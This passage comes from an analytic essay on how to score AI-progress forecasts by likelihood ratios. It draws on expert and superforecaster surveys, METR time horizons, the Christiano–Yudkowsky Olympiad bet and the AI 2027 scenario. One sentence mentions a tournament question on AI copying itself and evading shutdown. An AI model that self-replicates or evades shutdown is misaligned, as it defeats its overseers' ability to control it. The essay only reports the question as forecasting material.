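A famous result can also fail to separate two groups. In August and September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven problems that the Clay Mathematics Institute selected in 2000. Mathematicians had solved only one of the seven by the time of the survey. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), the median expert gave a 10% chance by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040.

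On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. He had found the proof with Claude, the company's AI. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain the software that checked the proof, certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

For 2030, the experts' median forecast was 20.4% and the superforecasters' was 20.5%. A "yes" therefore favours the superforecasters by 1.005:1, which would move a reader's confidence in them from 50% to 50.1%. The proof should have surprised both groups, and both may need to revise what they expect of AI, but it gives a reader almost no reason to trust one group over the other.

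The question does separate individual experts. A quarter of them gave at least 50% for 2030, and another quarter gave 10% or less. A "yes" favours anyone in the more confident quarter over anyone in the less confident quarter by at least 5:1. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) finds that disagreement between experts accounts for about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts across all questions, while the different kinds of expert hardly differ, so comparing professions would miss most of that disagreement.

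The adversarial collaboration had included a similar question about whether AI would be responsible by 2030 for solving the Collatz conjecture, one of David Hilbert's unsolved problems or a Millennium Prize Problem. The median concerned participant gave this 10% and the median sceptic 20%. The Riemann hypothesis is both a Hilbert problem and a Millennium Prize Problem, so if the judges agree that AI supplied the key pieces of the proof, the result will favour the sceptics by 2:1, even though many people would see it as a victory for those who expect fast progress.

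### An event and its official recognition

Dan Mayland, a professional superforecaster who also works on the panel, gave only 2% for 2027. As he explains in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, the question resolves "yes" only when the Clay Mathematics Institute accepts a solution. Clay's rules require publication in a suitable outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians, so a solution would have had to be published by the end of 2025 to count by the end of 2027. For the Poincaré conjecture, the only problem solved so far, the award came about seven years after publication.

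Mayland's 2% was therefore a forecast about the prize rules, so the Riemann proof is not evidence against it. He gave 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. The proof must appear in a suitable outlet by the end of 2028 to count by the end of 2030, and a delay as long as the one for the Poincaré conjecture would still make it too late.

When an event and its official recognition can come years apart, two forecasters may give the same probability for very different reasons. Suppose Ann gives AI a 25% chance of solving a problem in time and, if it does, an 80% chance that the institute accepts the solution by 2030. Ben gives an 80% chance of a solution and, if there is one, a 25% chance of acceptance. Both give a 20% chance that the institute accepts an AI solution by 2030, so whether it does can't favour either of them. But if a proof appears in time, that favours Ben by 3.2:1.

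The panel's explanations suggest that real forecasters differed in this way. Some with low forecasts thought that current AI couldn't make the necessary conceptual breakthroughs, while others pointed to the two-year rule. The proof is evidence against only the first of these reasons. Asking separately about a correct proof and the institute's decision would have recorded the difference.

### How the wording changes the ratio

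The biggest influence on Mayland's forecast was a statement by Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind. In January 2025 he said that DeepMind and a team of mathematicians were close to solving a Millennium Prize Problem, perhaps within a year or a year and a half. Press reports later identified it as the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Panelists with high forecasts often cited the statement as strong evidence. Those with low forecasts mostly ignored or dismissed it, and one cited the Clay Institute's president, who had said in June 2025 that AI was very far from saying anything serious about the Millennium Prize Problems.

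Hassabis's forecast period ended in July 2026. The Riemann proof came four months later, from a different company and on a different problem, so it doesn't fulfil his forecast. The forecast would look successful to somebody who remembered only that he had expected AI to solve a Millennium problem soon.

The next table gives three ways of turning his statement into a question. The probabilities are invented.

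| Wording | Insider | Generalist | If yes | If no | Does the Riemann proof count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind and its partners solve Navier–Stokes by July 2026 | 50% | 3% | 17:1 for the insider | 1.9:1 for the generalist | No |
| Any AI substantially helps to solve any Millennium problem by the end of 2026 | 60% | 10% | 6:1 for the insider | 2.3:1 for the generalist | Yes |
| The Clay Institute accepts an AI-assisted solution by the end of 2027 | 5% | 2% | 2.5:1 for the insider | 1.03:1 for the generalist | No, it came too late |

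The proof favours the insider by 6:1 under the middle wording and doesn't count under the other two, so anyone who chooses the wording after the result can also choose the ratio. The narrow wording would favour the insider most if it were met, because a generalist would have thought it very unlikely for one particular laboratory to solve one particular problem by July 2026.

Wording can also change what a percentage means. Murphy and colleagues first reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. According to a correction in a comment under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the experts had predicted that 23% of the panel would describe progress as rapid. Someone sure of that share would see almost no chance of a majority choosing "rapid". Dividing the 23% by another forecaster's probability of rapid progress would therefore give a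 meaningless ratio.

The two sides may picture different events even when a question is carefully worded. One sceptic in the adversarial collaboration warned that AI might only barely pass the test of copying itself and evading shutdown. People who expect dangerous AI tend to imagine an alarming "yes", while sceptics tend to imagine a technicality, so a question should state how strong a result has to be to count as a "yes".

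### Why fast benchmarks need not mean early AGI

An observation that both sides describe in the same way can still be irrelevant to their dispute, as benchmark scores partly are for Lifland and Erdil. Suppose that two forecasters with views like theirs both give 60% to a high score on some benchmark next year. These figures are also invented:

| | Benchmark matters a lot | Benchmark matters little |
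|---|---|---|
| AGI by 2032, before the result | 42% | 5.2% |
| AGI by 2032, after a high score | 60% | 6% |
| AGI by 2032, after a low score | 15% | 4% |

A high score leaves the odds between the two views at 1:1, but it widens the gap between their AGI forecasts from 37 points to 54, even when both sides update correctly.

Epoch AI found something similar when it analysed a survey about AI progress in 2025. Respondents who expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030 predicted the 2025 results about as accurately as those who expected it later. Epoch AI also explains why a high benchmark score might matter little. RE-Bench, for example, is a set of machine learning problems meant to track AI's ability to do AI research. Its tasks are tidy and give quick feedback, whereas real research can involve millions of lines of code and many jobs running at once.

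Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) give a different reason in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on capability. They also see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended tasks. Rapid gains on open-ended work would therefore count against their view. The Riemann result counts little against it, because a computer-checked proof is an extreme case of a checkable answer.

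Their argument about institutions bears on when AI will change the economy, and only indirectly on when AGI will arrive. If AGI is defined by what AI can do, a hospital that takes ten years to adopt AI doesn't delay AGI. Slow adoption is evidence for a late date only if the forecast requires AI to be doing the work, or if adoption is slow because AI can't yet do the work well enough.

### Whether this protects slow forecasts from evidence

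An insider may object that generalists can now explain away any result. Each time AI passes a benchmark, the generalist says that the benchmark never measured progress towards AGI.

A generalist can fairly say that benchmark scores don't matter only if they said so before the result. In the example above, a low score would also leave the odds at 1:1, so a generalist who gives benchmark results the same probabilities as the insider gets no credit when progress disappoints. Treating bad years for benchmarks as confirmation and good years as irrelevant means updating in only one direction, which the rule about expected evidence forbids. A generalist who predicted low scores has to accept that a high score moves the odds towards the insider before adopting the view that scores don't matter.

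Generalists who discount benchmarks should also say what evidence they would accept instead. A good way to find out is to ask both sides what they expect to follow a high benchmark score. For example, they could forecast whether AI will complete a tenth of ordinary freelance projects without help within a year of that score. If the insider says 50% and the generalist 10%, a "yes" favours the insider by 5:1 and a "no" favours the generalist by 1.8:1. The forecast tests the link between benchmarks and useful work, which is what the two sides disagree about.

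The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration rarely found theoretical arguments persuasive, but they named a demonstration that would raise their estimate of the risk tenfold. A generalist who can't name anything similar may still be right about AGI, but only years that pass without AGI can support that view, and each such year is weak evidence.

### Registering both sides' probabilities in advance

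Two people who disagree about AGI timelines can set up a fair test in five steps:

1. **Write a question that a stranger could settle.** Name the source, the deadline and the judge, and state how strong a result has to be. If some body has to recognise the event, ask about the event and the recognition separately.
2. **Give probabilities for every answer.** Both sides should make the same assumptions, for example about whether governments halt AI development. If the question can resolve early, they should also say how their probability is spread over the years.
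3. **Say what each answer would do to the AGI forecast.** This should include everything the answer would suggest about the world, not just its direct effects. The rule about expected evidence applies here too: someone who gives AGI by 2032 a 50% chance, gives "yes" 60% and would rise to 65% after a "yes" has to fall to 27.5% after a "no".
4. **Calculate the likelihood ratios.** If every answer leaves the odds between the two views almost unchanged, look for another question. Do the same if no answer would change either side's AGI forecast.
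5. **Publish the figures and leave them alone.** A revised forecast needs a new entry.

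## Likelihood ratios from forecasts that have resolved

Few people who disagree about AI have recorded their probabilities that carefully, but some published forecasts are careful enough to yield a likelihood ratio. The largest set comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, in which 89 superforecasters and 80 domain experts answered questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved.

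### Four results on AI

Three of the resolved questions asked how well AI would score on benchmarks: MATH (competition problems), MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects) and QuALITY (comprehension of long texts). Another asked when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for school students. AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that the two groups had assigned to what happened:

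| Result | Domain experts | Superforecasters | Ratio for the experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3:1 |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5:1 |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2:1 |
| Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7:1 |

Multiplying the ratios gives 65:1, so a reader who began at even odds would be 98.5% confident that the experts had the better view of AI progress.

That figure depends partly on what the percentages measure. The Olympiad question asked for a year, so its percentages concern a date. For the benchmarks, the Forecasting Research Institute describes the percentages only as probabilities of "the achieved outcomes", which could mean a narrow range around the actual score or any score at least that high. The second reading would overstate the experts' accuracy, because they gave higher scores more probability than the superforecasters did and would get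 credit for that even though AI didn't reach those scores.

We can estimate the size of this effect by assuming that both groups' forecasts were normal curves of equal width. The experts gave AI a 21.4% chance of scoring at least as high as it did on MATH, which puts the result 0.79 standard deviations above the centre of their curve. The superforecasters gave it a 9.3% chance, which puts the result 1.32 standard deviations above the centre of theirs. At those points the experts' curve is 1.8 times as high as the superforecasters', so the ratio for the score itself is 1.8:1 instead of 2.3:1. The same correction lowers the ratio for MMLU to 2.3:1 and for QuALITY to 1.4:1, and lowers the product of all four ratios from 65:1 to 21:1.

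MATH may need less correction than this, because its result was near the maximum. *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (Barnett, 2021), a similar question on the forecasting site Metaculus, resolved at 94.8%. "At least 94.8%" covers only about five points, so it is almost the same as a narrow range.

### Why 65:1 is too high

Multiplying the ratios is right only if knowing one result would not have helped the forecasters predict the others. But AI improved on all four tests largely because companies were building better general-purpose language models, so a forecaster who underestimated those models was likely to be wrong on all four.

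Epoch AI noticed a similar overlap between the benchmarks in a 2025 survey. AI models that did well on one tended to do well on the rest, perhaps because they all partly measure the same underlying capability.

When results are connected, the probability of each one has to take the earlier ones into account:

P(all four) = P(MATH) × P(MMLU, given MATH) × P(QuALITY, given both) × P(gold, given all three)

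To see how much this matters, suppose both groups think AI progress will be either fast or slow, and agree that each of the four results has an 80% chance if progress is fast and a 2% chance if it is slow. They disagree only about the chance of fast progress, which the experts put at 30% and the superforecasters at 10%. Before any result is known, the experts then give each one a 25.4% chance and the superforecasters 9.8%, close to the real groups' averages of 24.6% and 9.7%.

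| Results so far | Experts' probability for the next one | Superforecasters' probability | Ratio for the experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.4% | 9.8% | 2.6:1 |
| One | 75.7% | 65.7% | 1.15:1 |
| Two | 79.9% | 79.6% | 1.004:1 |
| Three | 80.0% | 80.0% | 1:1 |

One good result convinces both groups that progress is probably fast, so both then expect the other results to be good too. The combined ratio is 3:1. Treating the results as independent would have given 2.6 to the fourth power, or 45:1.

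For the real tournament, a rough correction is to ask how many independent observations the four results are worth. If every pair has a correlation of ρ, a standard formula gives

effective observations = 4 / (1 + 3ρ)

The geometric mean of the four questions' likelihood ratios is 2.8:1. Raising it to the power of the number of effective observations gives the combined ratio.

| Correlation between results | Effective observations | Ratio for the experts | Reader who started at 50% |
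|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.8:1 | 74% |
| 1/3 | 2 | 8:1 | 89% |
| 1/9 | 3 | 23:1 | 96% |
| 0 | 4 | 65:1 | 98.5% |

Nobody has measured the correlation between these forecast errors, so choosing a row takes judgement. MATH and the Olympiad both test mathematics, and the same families of models took all the tests. But the Olympiad gold came in 2025, after companies had begun training models to reason through problems with checkable answers, so it partly reflects a separate advance. Treating the results as one or two effective observations seems reasonable, which gives a ratio between about 3:1 and 8:1.

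The Olympiad result also deserves some caution, because its question could resolve early only if AI won gold. The other three results alone give a likelihood ratio of 17:1 if they are independent and 2.6:1 if they amount to a single observation.

An earlier contest doesn't add much independent evidence, since it used two of the same benchmarks. The AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt arranged forecasts of the best MATH and MMLU scores between 2021 and 2023. According to Sarma and colleagues, both AI experts and superforecasters at first gave far too little probability to scores as high as AI achieved. By the second year, machine learning researchers were better calibrated, but superforecasters' forecasts were still too low. In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt concluded that experts could forecast accurately with a little training and the right incentives. His contest makes it less likely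 that the superforecasters' errors in 2022 were an isolated case, but counting its results in full alongside the tournament's MATH and MMLU results would count some of the same evidence twice.

### Accuracy on the other questions

The experts' advantage disappears across all 38 questions. Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields had nearly identical accuracy, and the gap between the tournament's best and worst groups was 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. The four results are an incomplete record even for AI, because the resolved questions also included other indicators of AI progress.

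On climate technology, the superforecasters came closer. Both groups expected too much progress, but the experts expected more:

| Outcome in 2024 | Experts' median | Superforecasters' median | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, per kilogram | $3.50 | $4.50 | $7.50 |
| Carbon dioxide captured directly from the air, in millions of tonnes a year | 0.60 | 0.32 | 0.01 |

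These figures are medians, so they don't give likelihood ratios, but they suggest another explanation for the experts' success on AI. Specialists may tend to expect fast progress in whatever technology they study, which would make them look perceptive only when the field speeds up. The climate experts' mistakes are weak direct evidence about AI experts, who are different people, but a generalist would include those mistakes in the relevant reference class. If specialists do have this tendency, part of the 3:1 to 8:1 likelihood ratio reflects a general habit of expecting fast progress that happened to suit AI.

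Simple trend extrapolation did at least as well as either group. Individual forecasters failed to beat it or a formula that assumed no change. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change formula, but it didn't beat trend extrapolation.

This result gives only limited support to the insiders' method, because many of the questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen, and both formulas suit such questions. A rule can predict next year's solar capacity well without being able to predict when AI will automate research.

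### Why the superforecasters lost on AI

The superforecasters gave a 97.7% chance that AI would not win gold at the Olympiad by 2025, which is about as confident as any forecast that insiders have published. Someone who spread the chance of a first gold evenly over the Olympiads from 2023 to 2050 would have given 3/28, or about 11%, to one of the first three. This very diffuse forecast would have beaten the superforecasters by a likelihood ratio of 4.7:1 and narrowly beaten the experts too.

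If AI had not won gold, the likelihood ratio would have been 97.7/91.4, or 1.07:1 in favor of the superforecasters. That result would have favored the superforecasters much less than the gold favored the experts. A hit is stronger evidence than a miss whenever the two sides' probabilities for the event add up to less than 100%.

The tournament isn't a direct test of laboratory insiders, because most of its experts weren't from AI laboratories, and many may not have extrapolated trends. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* reports that the AI specialists expected certain AI capabilities somewhat sooner than other participants did. But the experts could win the comparison without being right about AI, because their average of 24.6% across the four results only had to be less wrong than the other group's 9.7%. An insider who had given each result 60% would have beaten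 them.

### From benchmark scores to an AGI date

The tournament asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%, so a "yes" will favour the experts by 9:1 and a "no" will favour the superforecasters by only 1.09:1.

A reader who gives the two groups equal weight starts with a 5% chance of a "yes". If the four AI results count as one observation, they shift the weights by 2.8:1 and raise that chance to 6.9%. Even the full 65:1 would raise it only to 8.9%, because evidence that the experts beat the superforecasters can't make a reader more confident of early AGI than the experts were, and they gave it no more than 9%. To support the insiders' dates, the reader needs a comparison that includes forecasts of those dates, or evidence that links benchmark scores to AGI.

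Both sets of forecasts date from 2022, and the forecasters should have changed their minds since. A reader can use the ratio to decide whose reasoning to trust, but should apply it to the forecasts those people would make now.

The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on the tournament's resolved questions with their estimates of existential risk by 2100, and found correlations that were all close to zero. This is a reason for caution about trusting the winners of short-run contests on long-run questions. The estimates concern catastrophe, so the finding doesn't rule out a link between accuracy and AGI dates, but it gives no reason to assume one.

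### The AI Digest survey for 2025

Another group of forecasters, who mostly expected fast progress, predicted benchmark results much more accurately. At the start of 2025, 421 people answered a survey by the AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress. Most said they had some experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and 90% by 2040.

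Epoch AI's analysis includes the medians and, for the minority of respondents who gave an 80% range, the share whose range contained the result:

| Measure at the end of 2025 | Starting value | Median forecast | Result | 80% ranges that contained the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
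| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Yearly revenue rate of three AI companies | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | 73% |

(Epoch AI raised the OSWorld result from 66.3% after publication, so the share in that row may refer to the earlier figure.)

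On the five benchmarks, the 80% ranges contained the result 81% of the time on average. Forecasters can therefore be specific about next year's benchmarks without being wrong unusually often. They were overconfident about revenue, where more than 40% of the ranges missed. Revenue grew about 4.8-fold during the year, after Epoch AI's correction for an outdated starting figure in the survey, while many respondents had assumed it would double or triple.

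The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median respondent gave a 60% chance of a rise for cybersecurity, 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and 65% for the models' ability to act autonomously. All three rose. The combined probability was 0.60 × 0.30 × 0.65, or 11.7%, slightly less than the 12.5% from giving each a 50% chance. Respondents who were good at predicting test scores therefore did no better on these judgements than someone who answered 50% every time.

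Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 had a mean score of −0.014 on the benchmark questions, and those who expected them later had a better mean score of +0.059. If these are natural log scores, the gap is equivalent to a likelihood ratio of 1.08:1 in favour of the later dates. Individual scores ranged from about −6 to 2, and a gap this small would often arise by chance (p = 0.39).

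This near-tie doesn't show that insiders and generalists are equally good at forecasting AI. Since 90% of respondents expected human-level machines by 2040, most of the "later" group still gave early dates by the standards of Davidson or the Forecasting Research Institute's panel. The survey mainly compares people who expected AGI in five years with people who expected it in ten or fifteen, and most of them had similar training and read similar things.

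Dwarkesh Patel summarized the period by saying that models had become impressive as fast as people with short timelines predicted, but useful only as fast as people with long timelines predicted. Epoch AI thinks the survey largely supports this, except that revenue grew faster than either side expected. Revenue is probably the more informative result for AGI dates, since customers pay for work that AI does outside a test. But it is weaker evidence than it looks, because a company can earn much more by selling the same abilities to more people.

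### Time horizons at the end of 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to forecast the longest time horizon at 80% success by the end of 2026, and the question is close to resolving. The longest horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The experts' median forecast was 3.4 hours, almost the same as the superforecasters' 3.5.

On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, with a horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes. Figures from the Forecasting Research Institute thus imply that 86% of the growth superforecasters expected by the end of December, measured in doublings, had occurred within 18 days. Superforecasters were predicting the longest horizon of the year, so later models can raise the answer but not lower it. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's update of 20 November (Kinniment, Shetty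 and colleagues, 2026), describes fast progress on abilities relevant to AI research and growing difficulty in measuring that progress.

The final figure, whatever it is, will be at most weak evidence for the experts over the superforecasters or the reverse. If both groups' uncertainty had a standard deviation of one doubling, a final horizon of 12 hours would surprise both, but would favour the superforecasters by a likelihood ratio of only 1.08:1.

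It is more useful to compare the superforecasters' 3.5 hours with the faster trend that Kokotajlo and Lifland had adopted by April, which implied about 6.4 hours by the end of the year. If that forecast was also uncertain by one doubling, any result above 4.7 hours favours it over the superforecasters' forecast. A result of 6.4 hours would favour it by 1.5:1, and one of 12 hours by 3.2:1. These ratios are modest for a disagreement that sounds large, because missing by a factor of two is only weak evidence against a forecast that was already uncertain by that much in either direction.

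Insiders have underestimated this measure as well. Cotra (2026), who now works at METR, recalls in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* predicting in January that the horizon at 50% success would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026, with a 60% chance of it being between 15 and 40 hours. The longest horizon was then about five hours, and extrapolating the existing trend gave slightly less than 20 by the end of the year. By early March, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, and Cotra considered the forecast much too conservative.

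But METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. That is a standard error of about 0.9 doublings, roughly the same as the uncertainty in Cotra's forecast for the whole year. The benchmark had too few long tasks to reliably tell a 10-hour model from a 30-hour one. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks on its time-horizon page.

The level of the horizon is also less certain than its growth. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the estimated human times were systematically off. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. If the same increase applied to Mythos at 80%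 success, its horizon would be between 4.0 and 4.6 hours, already above both of the panel's medians.

This affects what the reader learns about AI but not who wins, because the panel was forecasting METR's published figure rather than the true one. A forecaster could win by predicting METR's methods correctly, or lose because METR changed them.

Equal growth in the horizon may not mean equal progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) finds that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A trend fitted across the easier range could make past progress look faster than it was. If horizons kept doubling at least as fast once AI reached harder tasks, the underlying improvement must have sped up, which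 would be stronger evidence for the insiders than the horizon alone suggests.

The panel also underestimated progress on another benchmark, and this became clear even sooner. In late 2025, its median expert expected the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

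A reader's comment below that report makes the jump look smaller. The set had only 15 problems, so 33% meant solving five. Earlier models had each solved one problem, but together they had solved three different ones, so GPT-5.2 added two to what AI could already do. The experts' forecast was too low, but the test was so short that solving two more problems can look like five years of progress.

These results are only indirect evidence about when AGI will arrive. The panel's median AGI dates were 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters, and both groups also expected growth in time horizons to slow after 2026. Starting from about 3.5 hours at the end of that year, a horizon growing at the long-run rate would reach eight hours around September 2027, but the superforecasters' median date for eight hours was 2028 and the experts' was 2030. If the horizon grows much faster than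 they expected, they should raise their forecasts of the next horizon, but how far they should move their AGI dates depends on how much they think longer software tasks matter for AGI.

### The bet between Christiano and Yudkowsky

The Olympiad gold also settled a public disagreement between Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who both write about AI risk. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, from early 2022, Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI built before the contest would win gold in at least one year from 2022 to 2025. Yudkowsky gave at least 16%, which Christiano later treated as exactly 16%.

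The post also gave the likelihood ratios in advance. An AI gold would favour Yudkowsky by 16/8, or 2:1, which Christiano called one bit of credit. No gold would favour Christiano by 92/84, or 1.1:1, about an eighth of a bit. Christiano advised Yudkowsky to publish a higher figure in advance if he wanted more credit for a success. At 32%, the ratio would have been 4:1. Yudkowsky kept to 16%, AI won gold in 2025, and Christiano confirmed the result.

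Neither Christiano nor Yudkowsky fits the usual roles. Christiano guessed that Yudkowsky's forecast was the broader one, and said Yudkowsky held that the future is hard to predict. Christiano thought he knew enough to be surprised by a gold medal, and said that losing would suggest his own error bars were too narrow. Yudkowsky, the more diffuse forecaster, therefore gained from the surprise because he had expected faster progress than Christiano.

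Christiano originally added that if the two had equal weight before the bet, Yudkowsky should have twice as much after winning. A commenter objected that this was far too strong and suggested a factor of about 1.05. Christiano largely agreed, moved the remark to a footnote, and wrote that it would be reasonable not to update much either way because neither of them had thought carefully about the question.

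The 2:1 ratio correctly compares the two probabilities for an Olympiad gold, but the disagreement is about whether it also applies to the wider views behind them. Each probability came from a few hours of thought at most, and someone with a good general picture of AI could easily have misjudged how hard Olympiad problems are for a computer. The ratio between the wider views therefore depends on how closely the forecasts were connected to them. If there was only a one-in-ten chance that Yudkowsky's 16% and Christiano's 8% reflected their wider views, and otherwise both views would have implied the same probability, the ratio between those views would be close to 1.1:1.

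Christiano similarly saw the bet mostly as a test of his intuition about a field he had never worked in. He thought it provided little evidence about extrapolating trends, since theorem proving had almost no trend to extrapolate, or about whether AI progresses smoothly in areas that attract heavy investment. The two had looked for a disagreement that would test such questions better but hadn't found one.

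Christiano still expected a gold to change his own AGI-related forecasts, perhaps raising his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, which doubles the odds. Because he gave gold an 8% chance, the rule about expected evidence required him to lower his 25% estimate to 23.7% if it didn't happen. This update is separate from the one about whom to trust, because Christiano could learn that powerful AI was nearer than he had thought even if Yudkowsky had no special insight.

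Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that by the time the medals came, they revealed little about AI's progress. The systems from Google and OpenAI solved the same five of the six problems, just enough for gold. Those five happened to be no harder than problems AI could already solve, and the sixth was much harder than any AI had solved. If one of those five had been harder, the same systems might have missed gold, in which case Christiano would have won the bet.

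Christiano's separate forecast about the hardest problem would have depended less on that luck. He gave AI a 4% chance of solving it in any of the four years, but Yudkowsky never gave a figure, so we can't calculate a ratio. Both systems failed on the hardest problem in 2025, so someone who remembers only the gold medal will think Christiano was more wrong about AI mathematics than he was.

The bet and the tournament's Olympiad question also depended on the same gold medal. The question favoured the tournament's experts by 3.7:1 and the bet favoured Yudkowsky by 2:1, but multiplying these ratios to get 7.5:1 for "people who expected fast progress" would count the same evidence twice.

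## What to conclude when a sharp forecast misses

The best-known insider forecast is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo, Lifland and three colleagues published in April 2025. In it, an imaginary company automates coding in early 2027 and by the end of that year has superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best people at every cognitive task. The scenario includes many dated figures so that readers can check them. Progress in 2025 was slower than it depicted, and Kokotajlo and his colleagues have since moved their dates in both directions, so it is a good case for working out how much a miss should count against a forecast.

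### How the scenario has fared

In February 2026 the authors compared their figures with what had happened and expressed the results as a pace. A pace of 1 means that a measure moved as fast as in the scenario, and 0.5 means that it moved half as fast. In the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), they put the overall pace at about 0.65. Three of the results were:

| Measure | In the scenario | In reality |
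|---|---|---|
| Score on SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 85% by mid-2025, up from 72% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's yearly revenue rate | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's valuation reaches $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |

Scores on SWE-bench Verified rose only 2.5 of the predicted 13 points. Respondents to the AI Digest survey also overestimated progress on this benchmark, so the miss barely distinguishes the scenario from other forecasts.

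The 0.65 figure depends on how the authors averaged. Averages over categories of prediction gave 0.58 to 0.66, while the 15 individual predictions had a mean of 0.75 and a median of 0.84. The authors preferred the lower figures because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which they consider less central to the pace of AI progress.

The grade for time horizons depends on which published curve is used for comparison. Horizons at 80% success grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central path from the authors' April 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of an erroneous graph the authors had shared.

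By August, Lifland and colleagues estimated the overall pace at 0.7 to 0.9. Part of the rise may come from dropping the mid-2025 benchmark predictions from the grading, including the large miss on SWE-bench Verified.

The lowest grade in February was for the prediction of how much AI speeds up research on AI software, at 17% of the predicted pace. Kokotajlo explained in a comment on the blog Second Thoughts that the authors had come to believe the speedup in early 2025 was smaller than they had assumed. The speedup was therefore lower than predicted, but it grew at a similar rate to the one they expected, not at 17% of it.

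Suppose a forecaster expects AI's contribution to rise from 20% to 40% in a year, but it rises from 5% to 25%. Measured from the forecaster's starting point of 20%, it gained 5 of the 20 predicted points, a quarter of the predicted pace. At that pace, a milestone predicted to be two years away would seem eight years away. But the contribution grew at the predicted rate and was 15 points lower than expected throughout, so the milestone should come nine months late.

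In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) made a less favourable comparison, using figures that OpenAI and Google had published about AI's work inside the two companies. At 80% success, the task lengths in *AI 2027* were 111 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 114 times as long as Google's, a gap of almost seven doublings. Some of this gap reflects a difference between measures, since real research is messier than the benchmark tasks behind METR's time horizons. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than in the scenario, which is more damaging because it is an error in the slope.

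The comparison changed again in November, when Lifland and colleagues used METR's estimate of progress at Anthropic to calculate that AI was speeding up AI progress as much as the scenario had depicted for five months later. This put actual progress ahead of the scenario on a measure closely related to the one with the lowest grade in February.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, disputes how much of the acceleration came from AI. Anthropic's researchers may also have had more computing power for experiments, and if that grew at twice its usual rate, that alone would speed up progress 1.24-fold. Tadepalli had earlier explained the acceleration by assuming that AI made each researcher seven times as fast. In his model, this would mean Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best AI, which he finds implausible. When OpenAI asked its researchers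 a similar question, they estimated that the median researcher would give up 40% of headcount to use the latest AI instead of GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates that this implies AI sped up overall progress by only 10% to 12%, though he expects the true figure to be somewhat higher. If he is right, the scenario may still be ahead of reality on this measure.

### How the authors moved their dates

In April 2025, Lifland's median for a "superhuman coder" was 2030. In January 2026, his median for automated coding, a slightly weaker milestone, was early 2032. He and Kokotajlo then shortened their timelines in April and again in August.

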